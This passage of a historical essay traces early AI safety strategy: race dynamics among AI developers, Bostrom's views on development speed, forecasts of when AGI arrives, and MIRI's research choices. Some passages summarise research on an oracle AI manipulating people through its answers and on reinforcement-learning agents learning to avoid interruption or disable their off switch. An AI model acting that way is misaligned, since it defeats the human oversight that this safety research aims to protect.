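The Oxford Martin School, FHI's main funder, gave it another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study long-range technological change, a subject broad enough to include AI. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. A study group discussed Bostrom's book while he was writing it, and members of the group wrote papers on some of the questions that came up.

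FHI also tried to meet the people who might build AGI. In December 2012, after a conference for AGI researchers in Oxford, it held its own conference on how AGI would affect the world. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the keynote.

FHI's "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined "Oracle AI", an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle can cause harm even without robots or bank accounts, because people act on its answers. If it has its own goals, it can choose answers that get people to do what it wants. Even an honest oracle might recommend a plan whose side effects nobody is clever enough to notice. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act in the world, but could still be dangerous. People who wanted to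 build only oracles would therefore need safety research too.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects the precautions AI developers take. Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, and he and Armstrong had already written about AI arms races (Shulman and Armstrong, 2011).

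In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

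A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

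Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own precautions while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one where the teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

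*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams it is zero.

When teams know their own capability, a weak team cuts its precautions to make up for its weakness, while a strong one can be careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second team can win only by setting its safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level is down to *Δ*/*e*. The top two teams therefore take enormous risks when they are closely matched.

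These are the chances of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But once teams know their own capabilities, keeping them secret isn't always safer than sharing them. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's.

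More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large race is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If so, the danger should grow as AGI gets closer and the teams learn more about their capabilities.

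They suggested building trust between countries and groups, sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects, making agreements to stop a race to the bottom, and favouring kinds of AI where cutting corners gains little. They were less sure what to do about information, since secrecy lowers the risk in some cases but makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

The model is a strong argument for such an agreement. In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams give up safety without any of them gaining a better chance of winning. Precautions slow a team down, however, so an agreement to take them would also slow everybody down. That makes the model an argument for slowing AI, at least near the end of a race, though Armstrong and colleagues didn't present it as one.

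The model also suggests that safety research could help even reckless teams. If somebody finds a way to take the same precautions while losing half as much speed, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. For five teams with an enmity of 1 that don't know any team's capability, including their own, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about *μ* because it depends mostly on the technology, but supporters of safety research had reason to be more hopeful about raising it.

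In *AI arms race*, a Less Wrong discussion of the paper, a reader proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The discussion also included the point that developers need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. Adding either factor to the model would lower the risk. The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model omits these factors and nobody knows the right values of *μ* and *e*.

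### Is faster or slower better?

Bostrom discussed the race model in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on which technologies people should want developed first and how quickly. He still saw superintelligence as a defence against other dangerous technologies, but he gave more weight than he had in 2002 to the time people would need to make it safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI built soon has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that the other technologies together have a 10 per cent chance. If AI comes first and goes well, it removes the other dangers, so the total risk is 20 per cent. If AI comes last, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 28 per cent. But if they use the extra time to cut the risk from AI to 8 per cent, the total falls to about 17 per cent. Waiting is better if it brings the risk from AI below about 11 per cent.

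Bostrom also distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in some situation, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, so it adds up over time. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and going through it quickly doesn't make the risk smaller. He compared this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

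Faster progress reduces state risks, but Bostrom thought these were low at the current level of technology. If technology stood still for ten years, a catastrophe that ended humanity would be very unlikely, and the extra time to prepare might make the later steps much safer. So on Bostrom's own reasoning, delaying AI by a decade would add little risk and might help a great deal.

Bostrom was describing an imaginary lever that sets the speed of progress, and he didn't explain how a real government might pull it. Real ways of changing the speed had complicated effects. Cognitive enhancement, for example, would produce cleverer people who would speed up both AI and safety research. Bostrom thought this would probably help on balance, because safety research depends more on foresight and less on trial and error than AI research does. Muehlhauser expected it to do harm, largely because of Yudkowsky's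 argument that faster progress favours unfriendly AI.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom contrasted an impersonal perspective, which gives future people as much weight as present ones, with a person-affecting one, which is based on what is good for people who already exist. Most people alive today will die within a century unless something like a superintelligence finds a way to prevent it, so they have a reason to want AI developed quickly.

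Suppose AI built now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone alive from dying of old age. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 10 per cent, but about 15 per cent of people alive today would die in the meantime. Their average chance of being saved is therefore 80 per cent if AI is built now and about 77 per cent (90 per cent of 85 per cent) if it is built in 20 years. People who care only about those alive today should build AI now, while anyone who cares mainly about future generations should wait.

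Bostrom later wrote a paper on the timing of superintelligence that deals mainly with the interests of people alive now. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he warned in the paper that real pauses could backfire, for instance by driving AI development underground or becoming a permanent ban.

In 2014 Bostrom gave more definite advice about cooperation. He thought AI developers should start cooperating early, while nobody knew who would win, but in ways that didn't speed up AI. He suggested a moral norm, the "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Such a norm is easy to accept when AGI seems distant, so a company's acceptance of it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a six-month lead over its competitors.

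### Philosophy with a deadline

In "Philosophy with a deadline", the opening section of the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated a colleague's joke that winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. If the winner hadn't proved the theorem, somebody else would probably have proved it later, so the winner only made the proof available sooner.

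Bostrom suggested putting off some questions in mathematics and metaphysics to work on questions whose answers people need before superintelligence arrives. For many questions in those two fields, it hardly matters whether the answer comes in 2020 or 2060, and a superintelligence, or just a cleverer generation of humans, would be better at answering them.

It is hard to tell in advance which questions are urgent. MIRI's mathematics relied on theorems that Tarski and Löb had proved decades earlier, probably without thinking about AI safety. But when a field has only a few dozen people and perhaps a few decades, choosing questions that look relevant is still a better bet than hoping other work in logic turns out to be relevant.

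Katja Grace summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group that ended in 2015. According to her summary, Bostrom recommended work that is good on many moral views and in many possible futures, and where a little extra effort achieves a lot. He thought two activities did well by both standards:

- **Strategic analysis**, especially the search for "crucial considerations". These are ideas that could reverse people's view of what to do, for example by showing that a project they thought helpful is harmful.
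- **Capacity-building**, which means gathering people and donors who take the future seriously and can change their plans when somebody discovers such an idea.

He also mentioned technical safety research and promoting good practices among AI researchers as possibly cost-effective.

Slowing AI does poorly on Bostrom's first standard because it appeals to people who care about future generations but not to those who hope to live long enough to benefit from AI. It might also backfire if only the most careful developers slowed down. By contrast, few people have a reason to object to more analysis or better-informed donors.

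One of Grace's readers questioned the standard, arguing that people who want to do as much good as possible should choose whatever has the best expected result, even if it would be harmful in some cases. The reader saw one possible defence, that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, but pointed out that Bostrom hadn't made this argument. The reader also argued that capacity-building only helps if people eventually use the capacity, and that they will probably have to use it for something more controversial.

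Grace included the opposing view of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who had sat on the 2008 AAAI panel. Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought it might become a problem in hundreds of years, but he couldn't see how to work on it productively now. A reader replied that everyone would notice if Mars became crowded, but perhaps nobody would notice when work on AI safety first became possible, and that point might come too late.

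*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) said Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. His supporters compared the book to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which helped bring about restrictions on the pesticide DDT, though Bostrom's book mainly encouraged more research.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

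In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It brought together leading AI researchers and people from MIRI and FHI. GiveWell's staff had paused their own investigation of AI risk when they heard about the conference, and then attended it.

FLI also published an open letter, which many prominent machine learning researchers signed. They recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The letter linked to a document on research priorities that Russell, Dewey and FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had contributed to.

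FLI expanded this document into *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a guide for people who wanted grants. It divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something nobody wanted.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from tampering with it.
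- **Control:** letting people correct the system after it starts running.

Driverless cars and superintelligence both raise all four problems. The same guide covers stable goals for self-modifying AI and ways to contain a superhuman AI. It also covers unemployment, privacy and legal liability for accidents, so an engineer could support the programme without believing in an intelligence explosion.

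This makes it hard to tell what the signatures meant, and GiveWell wasn't sure how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. Their agreement would be a reason to take the problem more seriously, but it would also be worrying if they had signed without thinking about it, because the people best placed to examine the risk wouldn't be doing so.

Elon Musk's $10 million gave researchers another reason to take part. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 projects to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, about 7 per cent of what all the applicants had asked for.

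FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from this first round, nearly two years' budget for the institute. About $1.5 million of the round was for a centre for AI policy research under Bostrom, which opened in 2016 as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. FHI also joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which started the same year with a £10 million grant.

### Did the organisers avoid calls for restraint?

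The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for more safety research and did not ask anyone to slow down. In its guide for applicants, FLI likewise asked for research "not only on making AI more capable", and suggested that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty. A reader could easily conclude that capabilities research should continue at full speed.

The organisers had considered restraint and offered to pay people to study it. Their call for policy centres asked applicants to compare policies ranging from industry guidelines to mandatory regulations, including ways of monitoring software, hardware, projects and individuals. Applicants could judge a policy by whether governments could enforce it, how far it would reduce risk and whether it would avoid stifling desirable technology. This was a much more serious approach to regulation than the one sentence on treaties in the 2010 paper by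 Yudkowsky and colleagues, although regulation was still only a research topic.

FLI was also willing to campaign for a ban when it thought AI researchers would agree. That July it published another open letter, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose their targets without meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. Most of them didn't build such weapons, so the ban would have had little effect on their work, whereas a slowdown in AI research would have affected it directly.

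In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark described the aim of these years as bringing AI safety research into the mainstream. A call to slow AI would probably have driven away many of the researchers he wanted to win over, so leaving it out was very likely deliberate. But he and his colleagues may also have thought, as Bostrom and MIRI did, that research was the best thing to ask for. Tegmark's description of the aim doesn't show that they privately wanted a slowdown and kept quiet about it.

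The AI researchers who signed didn't need to know about differential technological development. Years later, Sandberg and four co-authors wrote in a paper on the concept that people had discussed it fairly widely, but only "within a limited community". The wider field adopted Bostrom's idea of speeding up safety work, but most of its new members had probably never heard that his principle also involved slowing anything down.

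### Working with machine learning researchers

Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by publishing at the conferences where AI researchers published. In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong had already proposed adjusting an AI's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses its off switch, and so has no reason to interfere with the switch. In 2015 he and three MIRI researchers wrote a paper on "corrigibility", or how to build an AI that lets people correct it, for a workshop at AAAI's annual conference.

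The following year Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents", which applied the problem to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it loses the larger reward. It may then learn to stay indoors even in good weather, and a cleverer robot might learn to disable the switch.

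Armstrong and Orseau found that this depends on the learning method. In Q-learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, a program estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will act as well as it can afterwards, so interruptions don't bias its estimates in the long run. Another method, Sarsa, bases the estimates on what the program actually does next, including any interruptions, so the program can learn to avoid being interrupted. Armstrong and Orseau showed that a small change to Sarsa prevents this.

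## Did the strategy assume that AI was decades away?

Most of the people who put safety research first expected AGI to take decades, but they didn't claim to know. Their forecasts allowed for it to arrive quite soon, and their plan would probably fail if it did, because finding mathematicians, training them and winning over AI researchers takes years.

### What they said about dates

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, since researchers had repeatedly found the problem harder than they expected. But the field was still making progress and the stakes were high, so they thought safety plans should "allow for the possibility of medium-term AI development". They didn't say how many years "medium-term" meant or how likely such development was. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance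 of human-level AI before 2100, a claim consistent with its arrival in either 2030 or 2090.

Muehlhauser tried to be more exact in a 2013 essay, "When Will AI Be Created?" He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed this was possible but thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Muehlhauser pointed out that if Aaronson was right, people could stop worrying about AI for now and work on something else.

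Muehlhauser himself thought nobody should be 70 per cent confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70 per cent confident that it was more than 100 years away. He believed this narrowed the possibilities quite a lot, but it is compatible with very different plans. Someone could meet both conditions while giving AI either a 65 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years. His view does imply a better than 30 per cent chance that a project needing 30 years would have that long before AI arrived.

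Muehlhauser also listed events that could change when AI arrived. A "Sputnik moment" might convince governments that AI was coming and start a race. But the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter thought the most likely obstacle was disinclination, meaning people might question whether it was wise to build machines more powerful than themselves. Because Muehlhauser was writing about forecasting, he treated disinclination as something that might happen by itself, and didn't discuss whether MIRI should try to bring it about.

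In January 2013, two MIRI researchers, Shulman and Yudkowsky, compared their estimates of when AI would arrive and found that they differed by almost half a century. The exchange took place in the comments on a Less Wrong post by ahartell (2013), *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*. Yudkowsky's median, the date by which he thought AI as likely as not to have arrived, was about 2035. Shulman's was near the end of the century, and he later averaged his recent estimates and got 2083. He expected computer hardware to improve more slowly, and he saw no sign that big innovations in speech, vision or game-playing software were coming much faster than before. Yudkowsky was astonished. Another commenter, Joshua Fox, was puzzled that the Institute's core researchers hadn't agreed long ago on something so central.

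Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Shulman did, but they had written the 2010 paper together, so its strategy can't have depended on a particular date. Yudkowsky still thought the date mattered, and he was doing technical research because he expected AI sooner. If he believed Shulman's date, he wrote, he would spend almost all his time and money on launching CFAR, the rationality-training group, and write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might still work on Friendly AI, but mostly for the benefit of his successors.

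Yudkowsky used the phrase "30 years from now" about an imaginary reckless AGI project, in the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed. It was probably a round number and not a forecast. He was equally casual about how long safety research would take, saying that maybe another 50 years of research would show how to get useful output from one kind of self-modifying AI that scared him. Someone whose median estimate for AGI was 2035 could not count on having 50 years.

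### What old predictions were worth

The strategists had good reason to distrust predicted dates for AI, including their own. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range, and the results were often fifty years apart.

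Armstrong and Sotala thought this was unsurprising. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody had seen a human-level AI arrive, so nobody had learned from earlier mistakes in predicting one. They also distinguished work that mainly takes sustained effort from work that needs new insights. A manager can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Singularity Institute believed AGI needed new insights, which made its date especially hard to predict.

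Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI predictions. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this because, of the 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the predictor would live, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The other is that AI is always about twenty years away. They found some support for it, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

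Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts depended on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts really recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, and whether they had appealed to expert authority. Several people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions properly:

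| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people trying to build AGI seem to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. One likely reason is that people who think AGI is close are more willing to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this sort of selection makes experts' predicted dates too early, apparently by decades. The median date in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of predictions, is 2037, so correcting for the bias would move it well into the second half of the century.

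Experts can also be too pessimistic. Muehlhauser's essay describes a poll of 43 participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, who guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One correctly guessed 1997, 13 guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one answered "never". People who extended the trend in chess programs' performance predicted the year almost exactly. Nobody had a similar trend for general intelligence, so safety researchers couldn't assume that AGI would arrive later than forecast.

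### What the experts expected

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. These are the median answers:

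| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

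Only 31 per cent of the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed replied, and AGI enthusiasts were the most likely to do so. They supplied 42 per cent of the answers and gave an earlier median date than any other group, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also points out. This explains why the overall median is 2040 although the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90 per cent date. Counting them would make that date later than 2075.

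An earlier poll shows how much the answers depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. Muehlhauser discounted the poll because many of the voters were students, and because "every aspect" might include consciousness, which some people think a machine can't have.

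Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected some time to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. The most-cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent. If they were right, safety researchers might have years to study a human-level AI before anyone built a much more powerful one. Yudkowsky thought it would be reckless to count on having that time.

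On average, the respondents gave a 31 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad, including 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe. Among the most-cited authors, the group with the strongest academic credentials, the 29 who replied gave averages of 21 and 8 per cent. Even these lower estimates gave strategists reason to prepare.

By the survey's estimates, a plan that needed 28 years from 2012 had an even chance of having enough time, while one that needed only ten years had about a nine in ten chance. MIRI's plan was closer to the 28-year one, since MIRI had one full-time researcher at the end of 2013 and Yudkowsky doubted that even 80 years would be enough.

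### Forty years or ten

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people work on AI safety. They can recruit ten more, who need five years of training before they contribute anything, or they can somehow get AGI delayed by five years. The table shows how many researcher-years of safety work people would do before AGI arrives. (A complete theory needed 400 in the earlier example.)

| Choice | AGI due in 40 years | AGI due in 10 years |
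|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 100 |
| Recruit ten people | 750 | 150 |
| Delay AGI by five years | 450 | 150 |
| Both | 850 | 250 |

With 40 years to go, recruiting adds seven times as much work as the delay. With 10 years to go, the two are equal, and if there is any less time, the delay adds more. Training uses up an eighth of the longer timeline but half of the shorter one, and a five-year delay lengthens them by the same fractions. More generally, if AGI is due in *T* years, training takes *t* years and the possible delay is *d* years, doubling the number of researchers adds more work than the delay when

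*T* > *t* + *d*.

The strategists didn't know *T*, but this doesn't change the answer much if they thought a short timeline was unlikely. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that *T* was 10 years, and otherwise expected 40, would calculate that recruiting added 320 researcher-years on average, compared with 50 for the delay. So recruiting was a sensible first choice given the evidence available in 2013.

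The calculation leaves out serial work, which recruits can't speed up. If the theory requires twelve years of it, a group needs a delay if AI is ten years away but not if it is 40 years away. Since Yudkowsky thought safety research was unusually serial, a shorter timeline should have made a delay especially attractive to him.

Recruiting and delaying also make each other more effective. When AGI is ten years away, each adds 50 researcher-years alone, but together they add 150, because the recruits can use the extra years too. This suggests an argument for recruiting first and slowing AI later, since new researchers need to start early to be useful, while a delay is most valuable once there are many researchers to use it.

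Leaving a slowdown until later only works if people can still get one when they need it. Yudkowsky thought it took decades to build a political movement. A campaign that needs twenty years to win a treaty has plenty of time if it starts when AGI is 40 years away, but not if AGI is ten years away. A long timeline therefore makes slowing AI less urgent but more feasible. Governments might act much faster once AI looks dangerous, but by then companies will also have more to lose. The belief that AI was probably decades away was a good reason to recruit, but also to begin some slow political work, such as finding out how inspectors could detect treaty violations.

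### What happened to the dates

Deep learning's breakthrough came just as MIRI was turning to mathematics. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet photograph-labelling competition by a wide margin, and progress in speech recognition and games followed. At the October 2013 meeting, Amodei guessed that somebody, probably Google, might match the human visual system within 10 or 20 years.

Yet AI researchers' forecasts didn't obviously get shorter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The 352 who replied, 21 per cent of those asked, together gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports another survey of AI researchers, from late 2019, which found a 50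 per cent chance by 2060. A small group who answered both surveys moved their 50 per cent date from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

These dates are later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the questions were different. The 2017 paper's definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than doing most professions as well as a typical person. It also surveyed machine learning researchers instead of visitors to AGI conferences. The later dates therefore don't show that researchers became more pessimistic after 2013. Still, the surveys gave anyone who trusted AI researchers about dates little reason to give up a long-term plan before 2020.

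Others expect AI much sooner than the people in these surveys did. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post in MIRI's series of personal essays, Harms discussed a 2025 forecast that gave a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years. He said this matched his own best guess.

The choice of strategy still depends on which of these dates is right. In the invented example, if AGI is 6 years away, recruiting ten people adds 10 researcher-years, while a five-year delay adds 50. If the 2019 survey's date of 2060 is right, 34 years remained in 2026, and recruiting adds 290 researcher-years.

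### Did anyone change the plan?

MIRI initially chose to focus on mathematical research. About a decade later, it had lost hope that researchers would solve the safety problem in time, and by 2024 it had turned to policy and public outreach. Shorter timelines may not explain this change, because Yudkowsky's median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was already about 2035 when he and Muehlhauser chose mathematics.

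Even someone who kept that median would have had to reconsider as the date got closer. In 2013 it was 22 years away, and in the example above recruiting would have added 170 researcher-years, over three times as much as the delay. By 2024 it was 11 years away, and recruiting would have added 60, hardly more than the delay. MIRI could have worked out in 2013 roughly when this would happen. But its strategy that year didn't include slowing AI as an option, so it had no reason to decide at what point it would switch.

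## Could safety research be useful before anyone knew how AI would be built?

MIRI's mathematics could make AGI safer only if it applied to the AGI that people eventually built, and in 2013 nobody knew what that would look like. It might be a program that proved theorems about its own code, a copy of a human brain, or a system that learned from data in ways its programmers didn't understand. If AGI was a long way off, researchers had more years to work, but they were also more likely to spend those years on the wrong problem.

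### Is there a bomb?

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell phoned Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, to ask whether the institute's research was likely to make AI safer. They went on arguing by email until late June. The transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) also includes remarks by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Tallinn wanted the Institute to build safety tools, such as "tripwires" that an AGI wouldn't notice and that would shut it down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or even before the computer. Tallinn replied that he saw the work as more like trying to defuse a bomb than ordinary engineering. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10 per cent or more, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease, who should look for a cure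 even if the timing is bad.

Amodei suspected that the whole picture of AI risk was wrong. There might be no danger, or it might look very different from what people expected, and their efforts to prevent it might be the most likely to cause it. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that the danger was real, but he thought people who didn't know how AI would be built couldn't prepare useful advice for those who would later have to make it safe.

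If Karnofsky was right, the Institute was wasting its donors' money. Amodei's worry was more serious, because it meant safety research could make things worse.

Karnofsky also had a general argument for waiting, which was that people would build narrower AI to help with research before anyone built an AGI. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but better than any human, and could quickly repeat everything the Institute had done. Tallinn thought this might happen but that nobody should count on it. He gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky didn't find unreasonable. But even if AGI came that soon, Karnofsky expected people to invent a lot of revolutionary narrow AI first.

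Amodei and Karnofsky were right that nobody understood the problem well in 2011, but Karnofsky's argument for waiting is incomplete. AI that speeds up philosophy would probably arrive alongside AI that speeds up AI research, so safety researchers might get better tools with very little time left to use them.

### Pei Wang's baby AGIs

In April 2012 Muehlhauser put the Institute's recommendation to Pei Wang of Temple University, who was trying to build AGI and was the chief editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), the two broadly agreed that AGI could be dangerous and would need careful handling, but they disagreed about what to do beforehand.

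Muehlhauser described differential progress more strongly than he and Salamon had in their definition. He said they recommended that people "accelerate AI safety research and decelerate AI capabilities research". Wang thought this was wrong, mainly because he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to the world despite having too little knowledge and too few resources. An AI like that develops new goals from its experience, so the goals its designers give it don't determine its later ones.

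Wang concluded that a safe AGI would depend mainly on a good education. He thought designing an AI that was sure to be safe was as impossible as requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. Researchers would learn how to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", as people learn to bring up children. Even a well-educated AGI could do harm through ignorance in a new situation.

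Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would keep changing its intermediate goals, but he expected it to protect its final ones, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. He also pointed to safety problems that people could work on without any baby AGIs. For example, nobody could tell an AGI to do what humans want, partly because nobody knew what humans want. Philosophers and computer scientists could study that question without knowing how an AGI would be designed.

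Muehlhauser was right about that question, but a safety theory also has to explain how to give an AI human values, which depends heavily on the AI's design. Programmers can write a formal description of those values into some programs, but other programs have to learn them from examples. MIRI also chose mathematics over philosophy in 2013 and did little with Muehlhauser's best example.

Wang didn't think anyone had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, though he was happy for the Institute to promote its own work. He had said that safety would come from more research on all related topics, so Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should also do their best to make bird flu deadlier, a comparison Wang didn't address.

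One reader of the dialogue noticed that Wang had given a good reason not to fund safety research but no reason to fund capabilities research. If building an AGI is like raising a child, but with much less certainty about the result, the reader argued, then building one sounds irresponsible. Another reader objected that most children grow up to be average people, not James Bond villains. Someone else asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

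The reader's point is a problem for both men, because the less anyone can do about safety in advance, the stronger the case for slowing AI, at least until researchers have something to study. Wang thought safety research had to wait until AGI existed, but he didn't think AGI should be delayed for it. That position makes sense only if the first AGIs are weak enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

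### Tools and agents

A year after the phone call, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell still didn't recommend the Institute to donors. Even if the Institute designed a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked its safety argument, he thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that switching it on would lead to catastrophe. He argued that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where people with decades of practice still make mistakes in security proofs, either in the proof itself or in what they choose to prove.

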